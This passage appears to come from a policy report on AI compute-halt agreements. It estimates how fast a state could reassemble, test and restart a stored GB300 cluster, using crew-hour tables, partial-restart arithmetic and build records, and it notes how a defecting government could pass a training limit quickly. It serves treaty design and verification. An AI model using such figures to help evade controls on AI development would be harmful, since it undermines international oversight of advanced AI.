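The next test is a collective-communication benchmark, in which many GPUs combine their data as they would in training. This test can be short, and NVIDIA's *DCGM Multi-Node Diagnostics* gives a ten-minute example. NVIDIA's *Multi-Node Diagnostics* also lists a tool that sends data between pairs of GPUs, towards a single GPU or across racks, which helps staff narrow down where a slow path is.

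Imbue learned to guess the fault from the speed of a training run. Runs that started at under a tenth of the expected speed usually had a network fault, such as a dead switch in the upper layers. One machine with a wrong setting for direct traffic between GPUs and network cards could hold a run at a steady 30% of the expected speed. Runs at 60 to 80% usually had faulty links. Random stalls took the longest to find, and Imbue's test for them could run for 12 to 24 hours.

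When a job failed and nobody knew which machine had caused it, Imbue ran smaller jobs on groups of the machines. For a 48-machine job, it tested six groups of eight, then eight groups of six. The faulty machine was usually the one that was in a failing group both times. The same method would work on 1,400 racks, with 35 groups of 40 in the first round and 40 groups of 35 in the second, if only one rack were faulty, but that is an optimistic assumption for a cluster this size.

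The last test is the burn-in, which takes three to five days on the schedule published by the hardware vendor RDP. The schedule has 2 to 4 hours of basic tests, 24 to 48 hours of heavy calculation, 24 hours of network traffic and 24 to 48 hours of real work. Staff also shut the machines down and restart them twice to check for drives or GPUs that don't come back.

| Test | What it finds | Published time |
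|---|---|---|
| Power-on and set-up | Dead trays, missing parts, loose management cables | About 30 minutes per rack (ASUS) |
| Firmware match | Components with the wrong version | 18 minutes for the main updates to a switch tray, plus reboots (NVIDIA) |
| Per-GPU checks | Bad memory, wrong results, unstable power | Under 10 minutes per tray, or under 45 for the longest (NVIDIA) |
| NVLink and other rack tests | Dead or slow connections inside the rack | Four-hour limit per rack, including the tray checks (NVIDIA) |
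| Link error rates | Dirty, loose or flapping links | About 15 minutes per machine (Imbue) |
| Cabling against the plan | Cables in the wrong port | None found |
| Collective communication | Slow machines and random stalls | 10 minutes for a short run (NVIDIA); 12 to 24 hours to find stalls (Imbue) |
| Burn-in | Faults that need heat or time | Three to five days (RDP) |

Nearly all of these tests can run on every tray or rack at once, so testing a larger cluster does not take much longer unless it has more faults to repair. Without serious faults, everything up to a short collective test might take half a day. An owner restarting lawfully would also want the stall test and the burn-in, bringing the total to roughly four to six days.

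A government breaking an agreement would have little reason to wait for the burn-in. A forbidden training run loads the hardware in much the same way, and it could pass the draft agreement's limit in 1.8 hours, long before a burn-in would finish. The government also wouldn't need to tune the cluster. NVIDIA certifies clouds whose clusters reach 95% of its reference speed, and it reports that clusters with identical hardware often fall 8 to 12% short of that speed because of their settings. A 12% shortfall would add about 15 minutes to the run.

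### Bring-ups of newer racks

Operators of GB200 and GB300 clusters report dates and benchmark results, but hardly any failures. rikkisnah's *Three Weeks in Batam* is a personal account by an engineer who helped Oracle's cloud business bring up GB200 systems in Indonesia in March 2025. The team spent three weeks testing the network and the machines against real workloads. The documentation was incomplete, new problems appeared constantly, and NVIDIA engineers were there to help. rikkisnah says that not every problem was solved by the end, and gives no count of racks or faults.

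*Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production*, from the GPU cloud provider CoreWeave, says that the company brought GB300 racks into its service "in a matter of weeks". CoreWeave's own software automatically checks each rack's health when it arrives. The company later ran a training benchmark on 8,192 GB300 GPUs in about two minutes, and the time nearly halved when the cluster doubled in size. This is good evidence that GB300 racks can work together in large numbers, though the reference cluster is twelve times that size and CoreWeave does not say how much repair work it did first.

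The next generation of hardware gives the clearest example of the gap between a working rack and a fully tested one. CoreWeave (2026) announced on 1 June that it was the first cloud provider to validate a Vera Rubin rack. The announcement gives no times, but Mentat's *Six hours off the truck*, a weaker, secondary source, reports that the rack passed its first diagnostics about six and a half hours after delivery and that the full validation run takes 147 hours, or about six days. If those figures are right, a buyer who wanted only a working rack could have had one on the first day.

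### Why a second assembly differs from the first

Much of the work in these accounts would not need to be repeated. Imbue's worst network fault was a design error, which a cluster that had already trained models would no longer have. Its missing internal wires would also have been found when the cluster was first set up. The Oracle team was writing its procedures as it went, whereas a state reopening a cluster would have the old ones, along with software and settings that had worked on the same machines.

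Long use has also tested the parts. Imbue's rule of thumb is that about 3% of machines with the newest hardware break every week, but most of those breakdowns come from a few bad machines that keep failing until someone repairs them properly. An operator that had found and repaired those machines before the halt would restart with a more reliable set. A halt soon after construction would remove this advantage.

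On the other hand, crews have handled every stored part twice, to remove it and to refit it, and Imbue's experience suggests that handling causes faults. Technicians had to reseat internal cables in about a quarter of its machines. Imbue thought this was because the fragile cables lay between the casing and the GPUs, where anyone working on the GPUs was likely to knock them loose. GB300 crews would not open the trays to store them, which removes the main cause, but the trays would still make two lorry journeys with dozens of cables inside. ASUS ships Vera Rubin racks in anti-vibration packaging so that they arrive in the condition they were in after factory testing.

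Over time, software licences and security certificates also expire, and the staff who knew the cluster's quirks move on. NVIDIA supplies the reference file for firmware through its own installation team, so the state would need to have kept a copy in case NVIDIA withdrew its help.

Nobody appears to have published results from taking apart a large AI cluster, storing it for years and rebuilding it, and failure rates from a first assembly are a poor guide. The share of trays that fail could be well under Imbue's 10%, because the design and parts have already worked, or above it if storage damaged the parts.

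### How preparation shortens the work

The cheapest way to prepare is to keep a good record. RDP recommends that operators save a baseline after the burn-in, with every GPU's serial number, firmware versions, normal speeds and temperatures, and the error counts at each network port. A state that did this just before the halt could compare each returning part with its own earlier measurements instead of a general specification. The record should also show which cable went into which port and which tray into which slot. When a repaired tray returns, NVIDIA lets staff skip the inventory update because the tray's network addresses have not changed. The same should apply to a tray returning from a depot.

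Inspectors can do little about records, since anyone can copy a file. They may even want their own copy, to check that the parts in the depot are the ones that left the hall.

Spares save time because a crew can swap out a suspect part and diagnose it later. Imbue found it useful to have 10 to 20% more machines than a run needed. A government could get the same margin without buying more machines by planning to train on 85% of its cluster.

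By rehearsing reassembly, a state would learn which licences had lapsed and which tools were missing. If the agreement let 100 racks keep running, crews would get some practice from their ordinary maintenance. Inspectors would more easily notice a full rehearsal, in which crews took a rack apart, trucked it to the depot and brought it back, and negotiators could forbid it.

The state can also test the network with no GPUs present. Training traffic follows a fixed pattern, with messages of known sizes between known machines, so test equipment can reproduce it. Keysight's *Validating AI Fabric Without GPUs* describes a product the company sells for this. Keysight compared it with real GPUs on 400-gigabit links, and the measured bandwidth agreed to within 1% for most message sizes. The published test used only 16 ports. One GB300 rack has 144 cables to its leaf switches, so loading a single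 rack's share of the network would take nine times as many ports.

Emulated traffic would help most if the state had stored its compute trays and left the network in place. Engineers could then find and repair bad links while the trays were still in transit. Emulation would not test NVLink, the GPUs or the connections inside a tray, and engineers would still need to check the fibres at the front of each rack once the trays were back. An agreement could require the switches to stay off during the halt, which would limit such tests to the restart. If the transceivers were in storage instead, emulation would help much less, because most links would not exist until crews had refitted the transceivers.

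### Starting with the racks that pass

Training can start on part of a cluster before all repairs are finished. While Imbue's staff were still cleaning and replacing links, they ran training jobs on 100 to 200 of the 511 machines, chosen partly by trial and error. Mission Control makes this routine by returning trays that pass testing to service and keeping failing ones out until someone has dealt with them.

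How much of the reference cluster could start training immediately depends on whether every compute tray in a rack must work. If a tenth of the trays failed at random, only about 15% of racks would have all 18 working. Those 210 racks hold about 15,000 GPUs and would take 12 hours to perform 10^24 operations. If the operators accepted any rack with at least 16 working trays and used 16 in each, 73% of racks would qualify, and their roughly 65,700 GPUs would finish the same run in under three hours. If only 2% of trays were faulty, about 70% of racks would have all 18 working.

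Partial restart matters more for a longer run. Suppose crews finish 200 racks a day for a week, and each day's racks start training the next morning. The first 200 would pass the draft agreement's limit in 13 hours. A run of 10^26 operations would finish about 12 days after crews began, compared with about 15 if the government waited for the whole cluster, because the early racks would do three days' worth of the full cluster's work by the end of the week.

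New racks can join such a run easily. After a crash, software written by Imbue repeated the health checks on every available machine and relaunched the job from its last saved point on the healthiest ones. Each relaunch could also include racks that crews had just finished. Repairs would continue throughout the run, because at Imbue's failure rate of 3% a week, about 108 trays would break each day in the reference cluster.

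The network limits how early training can start. Imbue reported that InfiniBand's automatic rerouting could no longer compensate once about 10% of the network had problems. MRC, the system that OpenAI and Microsoft use, could probably handle more.

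## How long each part takes to reinstall across a large cluster

Testing takes a hurried government about half a day and a careful owner four to six days, and neither figure grows much with the size of the cluster. Refitting the parts takes a fixed amount of labour, which a government can spread over few people or many. One formula combines the two:

elapsed days = (items × unit time) ÷ (crews × hours worked per day) + steps that cannot run in parallel + testing

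The fraction divides the labour, in crew-hours, by the crew-hours the workforce supplies each day. Extra people do not speed up steps that cannot run in parallel, such as waiting for the first lorry or pumping cleaning fluid through a pipe for eight hours. If a government keeps adding crews, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the other two terms determine the delay.

### A worked case: NVLink switch trays

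The reference cluster has 12,600 NVLink switch trays. If a crew of two takes the assumed half hour to refit each tray, the whole job takes 6,300 crew-hours. A hundred crews working 20 hours a day would finish in 3.15 days. That requires 200 people on duty at any time and at least 400 in total, working in two ten-hour shifts.

Suppose the first lorries take 12 hours to load and reach the hall, and the firmware updates take an hour, with many trays updating at once. With half a day of tests, the cluster could start training about 4.2 days after the order. Four to six days of tests would extend that to 7.7 to 9.7 days.

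With 500 crews, the refitting takes 0.63 days and the hurried government's total falls to about 1.7 days. Having five times as many people makes the restart only two and a half times faster, because transport by lorry and testing take as long as before. The careful owner gains even less, because testing made up most of the wait.

The formula slightly overestimates the reinstallation time because it adds the terms together, but some crews can test the first racks while others refit the last.

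### The parts side by side

One person can refit a transceiver, but a tray needs two people and a switchboard about four. Because crew sizes differ, the table compares the parts using the same number of people for each, either 200 or 1,000 on duty for 20 hours a day.

The item counts are scaled up from layouts published by NVIDIA, Cisco, Vertiv and Lenovo. Lenovo's parts list confirms that each rack has four cable cartridges. The unit times are all assumptions, so the crew-hours and days calculated from them are also uncertain.

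| Part in storage | Items (sourced) | Crew and unit time (assumed) | Crew-hours | Days, 200 people | Days, 1,000 people | Steps that extra crews cannot shorten | What stops meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transceivers in trays | 100,800 | 1 person, 5 minutes | 8,400 | 2.1 | 0.4 | Repairs to bad links, half a day (assumed) | Training across racks, if the other networks are capped |
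| All transceivers | 604,800 | 1 person, 5 minutes | 50,400 | 12.6 | 2.5 | Repairs to bad links, a day (assumed) | The same |
| All transceivers with fibre | 1,209,600 | 1 person, 15 minutes per module and cable | 151,200 | 38 | 7.6 | Repairs to bad links, a day (assumed) | The same |
| Switches between racks | 10,325 | 2 people, 3.8 hours | 39,000 | 19.5 | 3.9 | Loading settings, an hour (assumed) | The same |
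| NVLink switch trays | 12,600 | 2 people, 30 minutes | 6,300 | 3.2 | 0.6 | Firmware, an hour (assumed) | Fast links inside the rack; large training only slows |
| Cable cartridges and NVLink switch trays | 18,200 | 2 people, 11 hours per rack | 15,400 | 7.7 | 1.5 | Firmware, an hour (assumed) | The same |
| Power shelves | 11,200 | 2 people, 30 minutes | 5,600 | 2.8 | 0.6 | Status checks, minutes (assumed) | Everything |
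| Main switchboards | 263 needed of 350 | 4 people, 16 hours | 4,200 | 4.2 | 0.8 | Switching on section by section, a day (assumed) | Everything |
| CDUs | 175 needed of 350 | 4 people, 8 hours | 1,400 | 1.4 | 0.4 | Flushing the hall's pipes, 8 to 24 hours (sourced) | Everything |
| Manifolds | 2,800 | 2 people, 22 hours per rack | 30,800 | 15.4 | 3.1 | Flushing and leak tests, an hour per rack (sourced) | Everything |
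| Compute trays | 25,200 | 2 people, 30 minutes | 12,600 | 6.3 | 1.3 | Firmware, an hour (assumed) | Everything |

The day counts cover only refitting. Transport, testing and the steps in the second-to-last column take additional time. The cartridge and manifold rows include the labour of moving the trays in front of those parts. The cartridge row is for a halt in which the owner keeps the compute trays in the racks.

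The table has no row for grid transformers because a site with enough generators can train without them. With 1,000 people on duty, the 5 days and 10 hours that the 2012 drill took would be longer than the time in every row except fibre.

The fibre row is the longest and the least certain. *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, a blog post by the installation company Introl, gives 2.8 hours for a crew of two to install a GB300 rack's fibre with factory-made bundles, or 7.5 hours if technicians make the cables on site. The faster figure is 5.6 person-hours per rack. The table's assumptions imply 36 for the cables between one rack's trays and their leaf switches, including the transceivers at both ends. At Introl's faster rate, 200 people would refit the whole network in about six days instead of 38, which is less than the table's time for the transceivers alone. Either Introl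 leaves out some of the work, such as the switch end, or the table is too cautious. Introl gives no source for its figure and sells the service, so the true time is probably between the two.

Using the wrong time per unit can badly distort a total. StorageReview gives 100 minutes for assembling a GB300 tray in a factory, and using that figure in the compute-tray row would raise the total for 200 people from six days to three weeks.

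### What changes the order

Adding people of every trade in equal proportion shortens the time in every row by the same factor, so the order of the rows stays the same until fixed steps, which extra people can't shorten, change it. With 200 people, the CDUs are the quickest row. With 1,000, installing them takes one eight-hour job, but flushing the pipes can still take a day, so they delay a restart slightly longer than the compute trays do. Switchboards come to take longer than the cable cartridges for the same reason.

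Some types of workers are also harder to add quickly than others. A government could train a few hundred soldiers to slide trays in and out within weeks, but it could not train electricians that fast. If only 100 qualified electricians were on duty at a time, the 263 switchboards would take 8.4 days, longer than the cartridges take with 200 ordinary technicians.

Space also limits the number of crews, since perhaps only one fits behind each rack. That crew needs 22 hours to refit the rack's manifolds and everything in front of them. Even with a crew at every rack in the hall, the manifold row would take over a day unless other people filled the trays at benches beforehand.

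Transporting parts from a depot a few hundred kilometres away adds about half a day to each part's reinstallation time, because refitting can begin when the first load arrives. The number of loading bays at the depot matters more. If a single bay sends out one lorry an hour for 20 hours a day, dispatching the 240 loads of compute trays takes 12 days and the 120 loads of NVLink switch trays takes six. The tray-side transceivers fit in a single lorry. With one bay, 1,000 technicians would refit the compute trays no sooner than 200 would, because both groups would spend much of their time waiting for deliveries. Ten bays would cut the 12 days to 1.2.

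Lorries run out of room before they reach their weight limit. Lenovo lists each NVLink switch tray at 17 kilograms, so all the trays weigh about 214 tonnes, or under two tonnes per lorry before packaging. Tighter packing would therefore reduce the number of loads. A limit on loading bays delays a state only while someone else controls the building, because a government that had expelled the inspectors could knock a hole in the depot's wall.

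**Spare parts.** Lenovo recommends keeping 2% extra NVLink switch trays on site, as well as compute trays, and Introl gives a lead time of six weeks for a new switch tray. A few damaged trays would not hold up the cluster for that long, because crews could move working trays between racks. Suppose storage ruins 2% of the switch trays at random and the government has no spares. About 230 racks would each lack at least one tray, but crews could strip 28 of them to complete the others. The government would lose 2% of its capacity and some hours of labour. Spares are more useful to an owner who wants every rack back.

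Spare capacity helps a government that wants to reinstall quickly much more than spare parts do. The table already excludes surplus CDUs and switchboards. Excluding surplus power shelves too would cut the power shelf row from 2.8 days to 2.1.

The best comparison of setup times for a practised and an unpractised team covers only two eight-GPU servers, with their switches and management machines. In Principled Technologies' *Accelerate AI time to value with Dell Services* (2026), the testing firm's engineers, who knew servers well but had never deployed an AI system, took 53 hours and 15 minutes to set up the system. A Dell technician set up the same system in 8 hours and 11 minutes.

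Dell paid for the test and had racked, cabled and configured the technician's system at its factory, so the gap overstates the effect of practice. The unpractised engineers spent only about three hours on racking and cabling. Preparation took 21.5 hours, and they lost many of the remaining hours to mistakes such as making a start-up disk in the wrong format and forgetting to save settings before moving on. They also had to work out settings that the manuals did not give.

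A state that had kept its old settings and procedures would avoid most of that lost time. Hardly any of it would grow with the number of racks, so a team reinstalling 1,400 racks would not save 45 hours on each. Rehearsal therefore mostly shortens preparation and testing, and has less effect on the crew-hours spent lifting and plugging in equipment.

Microsoft, which works at a far larger scale, told investors in April 2026 that the time from delivery to live use for new GPUs in its biggest regions had fallen by nearly 20% since the start of the year. By July, it put the fall over the fiscal year at nearly 50%. It didn't say how many days this took, and practice is only one possible cause, alongside better factory testing and better software. Still, Microsoft installs GPUs every week and nearly halved its time in a year, and the US government could hire or conscript the same crews. A halt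 would stop most of that weekly practice, so the crews would lose skill unless permitted construction kept them in practice.

### When part of the cluster is enough

The number of racks the government needs affects the delay more than any other assumption. One rack takes 107 days to reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations, so 107 racks take one day. Refitting 107 racks instead of 1,400 divides the labour by 13. With 200 people, the time to reinstall the fibre falls from 38 days to about three, the manifolds to a little over one day, and the compute trays to half a day.

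Installation time for switchboards and CDUs does not scale down as neatly when only part of the cluster is refitted, because the first unit takes as long to install as it would in a full refit. A single CDU still takes eight hours, and its loop still needs flushing. The components that are quickest to reinstall across the whole cluster can therefore be among the slowest for a small part of it.

Racks can also join a run as crews finish them. If crews finish r racks a day, the racks complete r × t² ÷ 2 rack-days of training in t days. The run passes the limit at 107 rack-days, which takes √(214 ÷ r) days. If 200 people refit compute trays, they finish 222 racks a day and the run passes the limit in about a day. If the same people refit transceivers and fibre, they finish 37 racks a day and the run passes the limit in 2.4 days.

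The delay grows only with the square root of the refitting time, which weakens the case for separating slow parts. Refitting the fibre takes twelve times as many crew-hours as refitting the compute trays, or six times as many person-hours, but it delays the forbidden run by only about two and a half times as much. To double the delay, a negotiator would have to find a part that takes four times as long to refit.

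A training run of 10^26 operations takes longer than most of these refits, and the racks finished first can start computing while the rest are refitted. Their work makes up for half of the refitting time, so the 6.3 days spent on compute trays add only about 3.2 days to the run. These figures leave out transport and testing. They also assume that new racks can join the network smoothly, which nobody has shown for a partly refitted cluster.

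### What construction records show

Building a cluster involves nearly all the work a state would do in a refit, and much more, so companies' build times can be used to check the total reinstallation times.

The best-known record belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. NVIDIA said in an October 2024 statement that the two companies built the facility and the supercomputer in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. The cluster then had 100,000 GPUs, almost exactly the size of the reference cluster.

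The 122-day and 19-day figures both come from companies that benefit from looking fast. Later accounts repeat the 122 days, but no independent source appears to have confirmed the 19 days. xAI also converted an existing building, a closed Electrolux factory, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports that xAI then doubled the cluster to around 200,000 GPUs in roughly 92 more days.

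Published build times for Colossus 2, the second Memphis site, depend on the start date used. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*, an article on the stock-market filing of xAI's new parent company, gives 91 days. Bisnow gives six months to reach 200 megawatts, and about 15 months for comparable projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite images to date the start of land clearing to 28 February 2025 and the first working cluster, of about 110,000 GB200 processors, to around 19 October, 233 days later. The 91 days must leave out most of the site work, so that figure is closer to the time a refit would take.

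Colossus 2 also has the hardware closest to the reference cluster's. Epoch AI estimates that a second cluster there, with 110,000 GB300 processors, was running by 6 April 2026, and that another 220,000 had joined it by 15 June. That averages more than 3,000 a day over 70 days, a rate that would fill the reference cluster in 32 days. The dates are estimates from images and company disclosures, and xAI must have started work on the last phase before April, so the 32 days reflect how fast processors came online, not how long one cluster takes from start to finish.

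Most builders are slower. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers the interior, the racks and the network. For sites of a gigawatt or more, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the time from the start of construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a review of 138 American projects by a satellite-monitoring firm, found that the median build time had fallen by five months. The fastest was a Meta project that housed GPU clusters in large fabric tents, where crews had the first structures up 56 days after they began clearing land. SynMax treats the tents as an outlier, and Meta's average across 11 projects was slower than the industry's.

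### Why the records are upper limits

Refitting a cluster involves only part of the work of building one. In 122 days, xAI converted a factory, brought in power, laid pipes and cables, and found the faults in a network that had never run before. A state that has stored its NVLink switch trays has to fetch them, slide them in and test them. With the same workforce and its parts to hand, it should finish in less time.

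Every time in the table is below that ceiling, and the longest is 38 days, for the smaller workforce. If the state had stored every item in the table and the busbars too, refitting everything would take about 250,000 person-hours at the same unit times, or 62 days for 200 people and 12 days for 1,000. The unit times can't be checked against the records, because xAI has not published how many people it used, and new racks normally arrive with their trays already in place.

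NVIDIA does not specify how many racks were running when training began, so the 19-day figure bounds the time to a partial restart, not a full one. The racks also held an older generation of GPU, in eight-GPU servers. For a full cluster, the 92 days of the first expansion and the 32-day rate at Colossus 2 are better guides.

Some refits could take longer than those on record. A small country might not have the crews, pipes left unmaintained for five years might need replacing, and a state could lose access to its depot. NVIDIA's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories* describes a best case, in which Dell builds a GB200 rack, tests it, ships it, tests it again at the customer's site and hands it over within 24 hours. The fixed steps for one rack can therefore fit into a day when the factory has parts in stock and practised staff, but this doesn't establish how quickly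 1,400 racks could be installed.

### When an equivalent part arrives first

All these times assume that the government waits for its own parts, but it would use others if it could get them sooner. The formula therefore also needs a supply time, which is the shortest of the times needed to fetch the part from the depot, buy an equivalent, or divert one from another cluster. Fitting and testing take the same work whichever source the government uses. Storing a part adds delay beyond that work only until the government can buy or divert an equivalent.

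The depot is usually the fastest source of parts, at half a day or so. Locking it or putting it in another country delays only the parts that come from there, and the government then turns to the next fastest source. For transceivers, that might be a supplier's warehouse a few days away. For NVLink switch trays, Introl's six-week lead time is for a single replacement, and an order for 12,600 would presumably take far longer. Switchgear takes most of a year to get.

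Diverting parts from another cluster is often quicker than buying them, but it takes more labour and leaves that cluster short. Taking NVLink switch trays from another 1,400 racks would mean removing 12,600 trays as well as fitting them. If removing a tray takes half an hour, as fitting one does, 200 people would need 6.3 days instead of 3.2. The permitted cluster would also visibly shut down, unlike one that lost only its spare power supplies.

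According to gentic.news' *Colossus 1 & 2*, a weaker source than the others, the local utility built a 150-megawatt substation for xAI in 97 days. A government with transformers in stock, or able to take them from a power utility, could therefore also replace upstream equipment, even a grid connection, within a few months.

Supply times also shrink during a long halt, because a state could make replacement parts while the originals were under seal. Scher and Thiergart point out that almost any way of verifying an agreement would struggle against years of open defiance, since a state could use the time to build its own AI chips. Busbars, cable cartridges and pumps would be easier to copy, and the state would then only need to install them.
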